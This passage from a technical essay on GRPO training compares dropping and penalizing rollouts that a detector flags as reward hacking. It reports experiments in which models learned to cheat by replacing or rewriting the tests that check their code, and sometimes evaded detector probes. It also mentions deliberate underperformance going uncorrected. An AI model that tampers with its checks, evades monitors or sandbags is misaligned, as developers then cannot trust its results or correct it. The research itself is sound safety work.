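| Penalty equal to the reward for passing | +0.26 | −0.39 |
| Penalty twice the reward for passing | −2.12 | −1.56 |

If no sample in the group is acceptable, the penalty from the 2025 benchmark does no better than dropping the cheating sample, because it gives a caught cheat the same reward as an honest failure. It discourages cheating only when the group also contains an honest success. A larger penalty discourages cheating in both groups, but in the group with no acceptable sample it also gives the seven honest failures positive advantages.

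The one penalty run in which cheating became common, which used the detector with 90% accuracy, shows the same weakness. A correct program earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The penalty for a detected cheat was 3 points, so a caught cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, while a missed one earned 3.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.8 on average, more than failing honestly, so training kept reinforcing it. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1.

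Dropping many samples caused a different problem. In one run, the detector eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts, and dropping them shrank the batch. Correct answers were rare, so the model learned mostly from cheats that the detector had missed, and cheating took over within a few steps. Refilling the batch would have made the updates less noisy but would not have changed the share of cheats in them. The researchers saw this kind of failure in only one or two runs.

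Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* had suggested the same.

If this is right, the related behavior that remains after bad samples are dropped may be much broader than replacing tests. A model that reasons about how to get a high score would often find honest solutions that way, and a detector for one kind of cheating would leave those rollouts in. The framework could help test the explanation for the 0.9% by measuring how strongly training favored attempts to replace the tests under each method. But it doesn't establish that this pressure caused the remaining cheating.

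### When the detector flags honest work

The best argument for dropping flagged samples rather than penalizing them is that real detectors make mistakes, and a mistaken penalty does more harm than a mistaken omission. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct, honest solutions and the detector wrongly flags one of them. Dropping it loses one good example, but a penalty equal to its reward gives it an advantage of −0.38, so training makes that correct solution less likely.

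False alarms also matter when every rollout fails honestly. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, about a third of all-honest groups of eight contain at least one false alarm. If training drops the flagged rollout, the remaining seven still tie and produce no update. If it subtracts a point instead, the flagged rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the detector's mistake alone turns a tie into a full-sized update. An acceptability gate avoids this because it sets the flagged rollout's reward to zero, which it already was.

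The researchers think penalties reduce coding ability more because a mistaken penalty also discourages the good parts of a program.

The 2026 experiments further weaken the case for penalties. Wong and colleagues trained the same model on the coding problems for 400 steps, with ten seeds and a new probe and judge. The model learned to cheat in most runs despite the penalties. The new probe was trained on other kinds of data, which may explain the difference from the earlier result with a probe. A probe trained on examples of this flaw did suppress the cheating.

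Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also increased the pressure on the model to evade the detector. Under the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated and produced only wrong answers. Dropping flagged rollouts put less pressure on the probe, so the probe kept working better, although the model still learned to cheat in some runs. Dropping brought no benefit when the detector was a judge. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping flagged rollouts when the detector is a probe, which qualifies their 2025 finding that penalties work better.

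Accuracy before training did not reliably predict which detector would work. Detectors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than the real probe and judge, even when the real ones were more accurate. Errors that followed a pattern, as a judge's biases do, did more harm than random ones.

Dropping bad samples had mixed results on other tasks. In the medical conversations, the researchers combined dropping with a more sensitive probe and easier training questions. This lowered the rate of agreeing with a wrong diagnosis by 22.4 percentage points compared with no detector, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, but also lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the task of writing accurate biographies, the same combination reduced cheating by only 9 points, and using penalties instead of dropping worked slightly better.

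### Honest successes as protection

Both methods work better when the model can sometimes succeed honestly. Wong and colleagues compared two training sets, on which the model's initial success rates were 20% and 49%. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run on the harder set and in 60% of runs on the easier one. Cheating also emerged about 70 steps later on the easier set. GRPO's formula predicts an effect in this direction, because a single cheating rollout gets a smaller advantage when other rollouts succeed honestly.

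Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found a similar effect in coding tasks where models could rewrite the program that checked their work. In both models they studied, cheating faded, then returned when rewards for honest solutions remained scarce. Penalizing suspicious rollouts within GRPO's advantage calculation suppressed the cheating.

This strengthens the argument for supplying acceptable examples. When every honest attempt at a prompt fails, a cheat gets its largest advantage and a modest penalty has the least effect. Dropping the flagged rollouts on such prompts keeps most cheats out of the update, but the model still has no honest success to learn from. A developer could instead remove the whole prompt once the detector flags a rollout, and bring it back after fixing the tests or making the task easier. That would also keep out any cheats the detector missed in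 the same group. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

### A larger test

The existing experiments are too small to show which method is better. If cheating emerges in four of 15 runs when bad samples are dropped and one in 15 when they are penalized, researchers would need about 50 runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Runs with a probe cost about $60 each in the 2025 benchmark, so the 100 runs needed to compare the methods with one detector and one model would cost around $6,000.

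The test should include more than one family of models, because results on Qwen3-4B may understate how far related behavior spreads. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports that a tendency to cheat carries over from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. EleutherAI has built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, so researchers could train on some types and test on the rest.

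Each model would train with the same detector under four rules: drop the flagged rollout, set its reward to zero, subtract the reward for passing, or subtract twice that amount. The researchers would sort the problems by how often the model solves them honestly, and include some it cannot solve. They would also run two versions of the detector, one that flags every attempt to tamper with the tests and one that flags only attempts that turn a failure into a pass.

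If dropping does worse only with the narrower detector, then the spread of related behavior is probably the cause, and better detection would make dropping safe. To check the effect of batch size, some penalty runs could randomly discard as many rollouts as dropping removes. If those runs also learn to cheat more often, the smaller batch is at least part of the cause. If dropping does worse even with the broader detector and batches of equal size, the model needs an explicit penalty to unlearn cheating.

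## Whether skipping hides what the model cannot do

Skipping a failed group prevents a bad update, but it can also hide the failure from the developer. If the model fails a prompt every time and the software drops the prompt without reporting it, the training charts may look normal even though the model still can't do the task. Nobody then knows to fix the task, add an easier version or give a hint. How likely this is depends on what the software records and whether it retries the prompt.

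### Where failed prompts go missing

Even under plain GRPO, a prompt drops out of the update when all its responses fail, because responses with equal rewards get zero advantage. The usual charts may not show this. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the quantity GRPO maximizes can be zero both when every response to a prompt is wrong and when every response is right, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell total failure from perfect success.

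A filter can also distort the reported training score if the software averages rewards after dropping tied groups. With groups of eight and pass-or-fail rewards, every remaining group has at least one right answer, so its average is at least 12.5%. The table shows how a prompt would then appear in the score.

| True success rate | Groups that pass the filter | Average score in those groups |
|---|---|---|
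| 0% | None | No score |
| 1% | 8% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

Prompts that the model never solves don't affect this score. A prompt it solves 1% of the time looks much easier than it is, and a fivefold improvement there adds only two points.

Methods that predict ties in advance, such as GRESO and DEPO, don't sample some prompts. No new results are recorded for those prompts, so a wrong prediction can persist. GRESO reduces this risk by retrying prompts at random.

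The risk is greater when prompts gain or lose their learning signal during training. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained small models to call software tools and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no learning signal. Prompts moved between useful and useless as the model improved, so they consider a single filter before training unreliable. Their own rule skips a prompt temporarily, and only if every response was right in the last one or two epochs, so failed prompts stay in the sampling pool. However, for one of their two training sets, they had already removed prompts that were too hard or too easy for a model, so some failures were gone before training began.

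A prompt can also fail every time because its answer key is wrong or a unit test is broken. Skipping such a prompt is good for the model, but the developer never learns about the fault. If a model deliberately underperformed on some prompts, skipping them would also leave the underperformance uncorrected.

### Eight failures are weak evidence of inability

A wholly failed group doesn't show that the model is unable to solve the prompt. If p is the success rate and G the group size, all the rollouts fail with probability

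(1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 28% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible after a run of failures. That rate is 31% after eight failures and 2.3% after 128.

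The share of failed groups that come from impossible prompts also depends on the training set. Suppose the model cannot solve 20 of 100 prompts and solves each of the other 80 in a tenth of its attempts. With eight rollouts per prompt, every rollout fails in about 54 groups. About 34 of those groups come from prompts the model can solve, so a developer who treated all 54 prompts as beyond the model would be wrong about most of them.

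*Reinforce-Ada* draws a similar conclusion, describing the lost signal on hard prompts as "a statistical artifact of undersampling" rather than a limit of the model. It proposes drawing more samples, which works for a prompt with a 5% success rate because 64 rollouts would almost always include a success. More samples can't help if the success rate is zero, and at 0.1% all 64 rollouts would still fail 94% of the time.

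### How reliable difficulty labels are

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such labels. It re-examines a claim by Chen, He and Zhao that some hard prompts are "unlearnable", meaning that the model occasionally solves them but barely improves on them with training. Chakma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 MATH problems using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

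The model did improve on the prompts in the published "unlearnable" list. Over 100 training steps, their average reward rose by 0.033, about a third of the 0.110 gain on prompts labeled learnable. The gain on easy prompts was 0.367. Separate tests with 256 attempts per prompt found a larger gain, of 12 to 13 percentage points between the start and step 120.

The rule behind the list starts with prompts that the model solves at most 10% of the time, then sets aside those that earned no reward in training. In the five new runs, it set aside 218 of 292 hard prompts. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per prompt, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once. One success is weak evidence of ability, since an answer checker can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess. Still, the result shows that a prompt that earned no reward during training isn't necessarily impossible for the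 model. The other 102 prompts may be impossible, or the model may solve them about once in a few hundred attempts.

Using more runs made the problem worse, because the rule set aside a prompt if even one of the five runs gave it no reward. That left only 74 prompts. When the researchers set aside a prompt only if all five runs gave it no reward, 228 remained. So 154 of the 218 prompts set aside under the first rule had earned a reward in at least one run. Lists built from single runs contained 145 to 150 prompts, so the choice of rule affected the length of the list far more than the choice of run did.

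Chakma and colleagues then asked how many attempts a developer needs to get a reliable list of prompts with a success rate of 10% or less. They measured agreement between two lists as the number of prompts on both, divided by the number on at least one. The last column converts this to the number of prompts that two lists of 100 would share.

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement | Prompts shared by two lists of 100 |
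|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95 |

With eight rollouts, one success puts the observed rate above 10%, so the label means that all eight failed. If a developer listed the prompts with this label and then sampled the same model again, nearly a quarter of them would get at least one success.

These figures come from a statistical model of how success rates vary across the prompts. To test it, the researchers predicted agreement of 0.81 at 40 rollouts and 0.84 at 64 before collecting the data. They measured 0.85 and 0.87, within the stated margins. The figure of 242 extrapolates beyond the 128 rollouts used to fit the model, and they advise against relying on it without measuring it directly. The numbers also depend on how many prompts lie near the cutoff, so another model or dataset would need a different number of rollouts.

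Most of the disagreement came from sampling rather than from differences between trained models. With 32 rollouts per prompt, agreement was only 0.80 between two lists from the same model, compared with 0.75 between lists from different training runs.

How a developer combines attempts also matters. Pooling 128 attempts into one success rate gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting the same number into four blocks of 32, and requiring every block to label the prompt hard, lowered it to 0.79. This is a reason to keep a running count of successes for each prompt instead of a count of failed groups. Because the model changes during training, older attempts should gradually count for less.

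### Whether missing updates explain slow learning

If skipping were the reason hard prompts improve slowly, those prompts should receive few or no updates. Chakma and colleagues could check this because their training software recorded every reward before dropping tied groups.

| Published label | Prompts | Appearances dropped as ties | Updates per prompt in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 586 | 21.3% | 5.26 |
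| Learnable | 159 | 53.2% | 3.13 |
| Unlearnable | 156 | 68.2% | 2.14 |

All 156 "unlearnable" prompts received at least one update across the five runs, and 35 of them received at least as many as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. The updates were also about 17% larger on these prompts than on easy ones, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a single success among eight responses a large advantage. A lack of updates therefore doesn't explain the slow learning.

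This is good evidence about those 156 prompts, but the published list was a poor place to look for prompts that never produce an update. The rule used to build it had already removed prompts with no reward, which are the most likely to produce no updates. Five runs also give a prompt more chances than the single run most developers would do. If a prompt appears about seven times in a run, and each appearance has a 32% chance of producing an update, there is roughly an 8% chance that it produces none in that run.

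The remaining explanation the researchers consider is that the model learns little from the rare correct answers, perhaps because the reasoning behind them is poor. They could not test this because they had not stored the responses.

They also tested removing hard prompts from training entirely. One version left out the fifth of prompts that all five runs had flagged as hard, and another left out the two-fifths that at least one run had flagged. On 2,000 unseen problems, average accuracy was 45.0% in both cases, compared with 45.1% for training on all the prompts. Removing two-fifths of the prompts at random lowered it to 44.5%.

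This supports skipping as a way to save computation, at least for a small model. It also means a developer couldn't have discovered the missing prompts from the average test score. An average over thousands of problems can hide a complete failure on one kind, so the developer needs to break the scores down by task and difficulty.

### Uneven losses across tasks and models

When a model trains on several tasks at once, filtering can change the mixture. Let w_k be the share of prompts drawn from task k, and z_k the share of that task's groups that tie. After filtering, the task's share of the batch is

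w_k (1 − z_k) / Σ_j w_j (1 − z_j)

Suppose a developer draws equally from two tasks, and 80% of groups tie on the first and 20% on the second. After the filter removes the tied groups, the first task makes up only 20% of the batch. Plain GRPO has the same imbalance, but a filter that refills the batch makes it harder to notice, because the batch is full of informative groups even though the first task's share has fallen from 50% to 20%.

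Ramesh and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle: arithmetic (Countdown), logic (Zebra) and finding the rule behind a pattern (ARC). In one version, an algorithm increased the weight of whichever task the model was doing badly on. It gave ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 0.45 of the batch after filtering, because so many of its groups tied.

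The solution, MT-GRPO, adjusts the task weights according to the actual rewards and how fast each task is improving. It also uses a sampler that keeps drawing prompts until each task has its intended number of untied groups or the sampler reaches a resampling limit. To save time, the sampler draws extra prompts from tasks that often tie. The table shows accuracy on the three puzzles, and the worst task may differ between methods.

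| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adjusted weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal weights with the new sampler | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| MT-GRPO, with both parts | 58.8% | Not given here |

Adjusting the weights without fixing the sampling raised accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average. Fixing only the sampling improved on DAPO by both measures, though by only two points on the worst task. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a more varied mix of tasks, worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with MT-GRPO.

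The sampler restores the balance between tasks but not within them. To fill ARC's share, it takes whichever ARC prompts produce untied groups. These are usually of medium difficulty, so the hardest ARC prompts can still be left out. If the model fails an entire task, the sampler reaches its limit and that task stays underrepresented.

Small models have more to lose from filtering because they fail more often. In *COPO*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that groups in which every answer fails make up most of a small model's data, so dropping them wastes most of what it generated. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same amount of data with GRPO and with DAPO, which filters out such groups. On MATH-500, the smaller model scored 55.8% with GRPO and 55.9% with DAPO, and the larger one scored 63.6% and 62.2%. Filtering therefore brought no clear benefit when the dropped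 data couldn't be replaced.

Han and colleagues also tried learning from the failed groups. They compared each prompt's average reward with the average for the whole batch, which gives every response in a failed group the same negative advantage. Using this method only for groups with no right answers raised the smaller model's score from 55.8% to 58.9%. The gain suggests some of the discarded groups were useful, but the comparison gives only one score per method and no margin of error.

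### What a count of ties can reveal

Defenders of gates can fairly reply that skipping need not conceal failures, because a gate has to detect a failed group before dropping it and can therefore count it. Plain GRPO gives the same group zero advantages without flagging the failure. A developer could therefore learn more about the model's deficits from a gate that records its decisions than from ordinary training.

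*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* turns this count into the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR), the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.000001. In practice, these are the groups whose rewards are all equal. Calculating the ACR takes almost no extra compute because GRPO already computes the standard deviations. With ordinary GRPO, the average rate was 45% for a model with half a billion parameters and 28% for one with 14 billion.

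The paper tests whether the rate gives early warning of poor results. It covers 245 training runs that combine five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500. The best-fitting line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR

so a run with an early rate of 20% would reach about 45.5% accuracy, and one with a rate of 50% about 36.6%. The line accounts for 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

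The relationship is strong, but the runs differed in ways that affect both quantities. A small model on hard problems ties more often and ends up less accurate, whether or not the ties limit its learning. The result doesn't show how well the rate would predict the outcome for one model on one dataset, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

The rate also combines groups that are all wrong with groups that are all right. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all right, and only the all-wrong groups suggest something the model cannot do. The rate can also miss failures under graded rewards, because wrong answers with slightly different scores don't tie.

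The same paper uses the rate to decide when to add the imaginary rewards described earlier. Its method, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), adds them to tied groups when the rate exceeds a threshold that changes during training. The number of imaginary rewards is

K = G × √ACR

rounded up, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of G. If all the real responses failed, the imaginary rewards are evenly spaced from 0.1 down to 0.1/K. They affect the mean and standard deviation, but the model doesn't train on them because no text goes with them.

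Suppose five of the eight groups in a batch have tied rewards. AVSPO then adds seven imaginary rewards to each tied group, and every response in a wholly failed group gets an advantage of −0.77. The small value of 0.1 hardly affects this result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. AVSPO therefore gives failed groups a substantial uniform penalty and entirely correct groups a uniform reward.

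With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AVSPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 67.2%, averaged over five seeds. Applying it only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%. In a separate comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 65.0%, dropping the ties without replacing them scored 67.1%, DAPO scored 68.3%, and AVSPO scored 74.1%. DAPO also needed 1.8 times as many rollouts. These gains are surprisingly large if failed groups carry as little information as the earlier calculation suggests, which is a reason to test uniform penalties further, especially on models that already solve many of the training problems.

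The results also suggest that training on a narrow set of problems can be risky. All these models trained on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Afterward it scored 49.8% with GRPO and 59.3% with AVSPO, even though its scores on harder mathematics had risen. Differences in how the models format their answers may account for part of the drop, but a developer who tested only on problems like those in the training set would have missed it entirely.

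### Keeping failures visible

These findings suggest several inexpensive habits for anyone who uses a gate:

- **Log rewards before filtering.** Record every group, including the number of acceptable responses and the reason for any skip. If the software adds imaginary rewards, calculate the tie rate from the real ones, because otherwise it falls automatically.
- **Report skip rates by task.** Count all-wrong and all-right groups separately, and show each task's share of the batch before and after filtering. Include prompts that a predictor skipped without sampling.
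- **Record attempts as well as successes.** "No success in eight attempts" and "no success in 128 attempts" support very different conclusions, so a label such as "unsolvable" should always come with the number of attempts.
- **Retest skipped prompts.** Give each one some chance of returning, and test a random selection more thoroughly at regular intervals. Retesting should include solved prompts, because the model may forget how to solve them.
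- **Read some of the persistent failures.** A person can often spot a wrong answer key or broken test that would look like inability in the logs. This requires storing at least a sample of the responses.
- **Evaluate on an unfiltered set.** It should contain prompts that the gate would skip, and the results should show each task and difficulty level separately.

The number of attempts used in retesting can vary by prompt. Chakma and colleagues tried a procedure that stops once the evidence is clear, with a minimum of eight attempts and a maximum of 64. It averaged 20.3 attempts per prompt instead of a fixed 32, and disagreement with a much deeper evaluation fell from 6.7% to 4.9%. Final test accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points, so the procedure labeled prompts more accurately with fewer attempts but did not clearly improve the model.

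### An experiment that could measure the concealment

To find out how much a gate hides, researchers could attempt every prompt several hundred times before training and sort the prompts by task and success rate. They would then train the same model in four ways with the same total number of rollouts: plain GRPO, dropping ties and refilling the batch, skipping predicted ties, and skipping predicted ties but retesting them regularly. At several points during training, they would measure every prompt again, including those the gate had skipped. With 1,000 prompts and 256 attempts per prompt, each measurement takes 256,000 responses. This is realistic for a small model, since Chakma and colleagues generated about 213,000 for their two advance predictions alone, using a single consumer graphics card.

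The researchers should plant some deficits in advance, such as a few prompts with wrong answer keys and a small task that the model can't solve without a hint. A second team would then try to identify them from the training logs alone. Comparing the team's success with filtered and unfiltered logs would show how much the removed entries matter.

If the second team finds the planted faults from the unfiltered logs, better logging solves most of the problem for prompts that the model still samples. If many skipped prompts become solvable without the logs showing it, developers need to retest skipped prompts. If prompts end up with lower success rates in the skipping runs than under plain GRPO, the gate both conceals the deficit and keeps the model from overcoming it.
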